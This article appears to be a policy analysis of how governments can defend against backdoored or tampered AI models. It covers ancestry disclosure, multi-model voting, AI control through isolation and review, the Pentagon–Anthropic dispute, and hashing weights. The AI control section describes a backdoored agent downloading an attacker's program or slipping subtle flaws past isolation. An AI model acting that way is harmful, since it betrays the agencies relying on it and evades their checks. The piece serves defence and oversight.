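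A ban based on the supplier's nationality would miss Chinese-derived models sold by American companies. Nvidia and Cursor's maker, for example, have both built models on Chinese weights. A ban on every descendant of a Chinese model would cover these, but it would also exclude useful products with no sign of a backdoor, and buyers would need reliable records of ancestry to enforce it. It would make more sense to require suppliers to disclose a model's ancestry for all purchases, and to restrict Chinese-derived models only in sensitive work.

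Bans also don't stop a foreign state from tampering with an American model. A ministry might even become less careful if it assumed that every approved model was safe.

### Buying from several developers

If a government depends on one company's model, a single backdoor could reach all its departments. Buying from several developers limits the damage but increases the chance that at least one of the models is compromised.

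If a government uses models from three developers, and each model has an independent 5% chance of carrying a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If each department uses only one model, the government is more likely to have a backdoor somewhere, but a single backdoored model would affect only some departments rather than all of them.

The benefit is greater if the models check each other. If the government acts only when at least two of the three agree, an attacker would normally have to compromise two of them, and the chance that two or more carry a backdoor is about 0.7%. That figure holds only if the models are compromised independently, which they won't be if they share a parent model or were trained on the same poisoned web pages. Banerjee and Aarne want research on arrangements like this for high-stakes decisions. Running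 three models costs roughly three times as much as running one, so it makes more sense for decisions about military targets than for routine letters.

### Limiting what a model may do

Another option, called AI control, is to assume that a model might be compromised and restrict what it can do. Banerjee and Aarne compare it to "zero trust" in network security, where a system keeps checking every user and device, even those already inside the network.

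A ministry could run a coding agent on an isolated machine, give it only the files it needs, and have a person or another model review its work before anyone uses it. If a backdoored agent tried to download an attacker's program, the network could block the attempt, even if nobody had found the backdoor's trigger. Isolation would offer less protection if the agent inserted a subtle security flaw into the code it was asked to write.

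A buyer can impose control without the developer's weights or training data. But a tightly restricted agent is less useful, and officials under pressure will be tempted to loosen the restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne consider control the least developed of the main defences.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US law lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk" from sensitive systems. The definition fits tampering well because it covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system or maliciously introduce an unwanted function.

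In early 2026 the department used this power against Anthropic, after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change how it behaved during a military operation if the company thought those limits were being crossed. Anthropic replied that it lacked the access to do this. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the department's action in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel measure under another law.

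There is no public evidence that Anthropic tampered with anything, and the dispute began over contract terms. But any military that relies on a private company's model has reason to worry about unwanted changes. It can reduce the risk without excluding the company, for example by running the model on its own computers, keeping a hash of the version it has tested, and refusing any update until it has tested that too. This would prevent a silent change after delivery, though not a backdoor already in the weights.

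Using the power in a contract dispute may also harm security. A developer that discovers tampering needs to tell the government quickly, and it may hesitate if it fears the government will respond by cutting it off.

### Government access as a way in

Several of these measures would give officials or auditors closer access to frontier models, and that access could be used to tamper with them. An intelligence officer who breaks into a training cluster for an exercise can temporarily do whatever a foreign spy could do there. A foreign service could recruit that officer, or steal the report on how the exercise succeeded. The US government might not keep a list of AI companies' weaknesses secure. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

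A government might itself want to tamper with a model, for instance to spy on foreign customers. The three state laws offer little protection against this, since their definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

A company can reduce these dangers by giving evaluators and auditors read-only access, since they rarely need to change anything. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their notes. For exercises that involve write access, the company could hash the weights and training data beforehand and check them against the hashes afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne propose running attempts to alter models on separate test systems, mainly to avoid ruining an expensive training run. This would also keep the attackers' changes out of real products.

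These precautions may not reassure foreign governments, because they would have to take the US government's word that its agencies had changed nothing. An outside body that other countries trusted could hold copies of the hashes, so that a German ministry, for example, could check that it was using the same weights as American customers.
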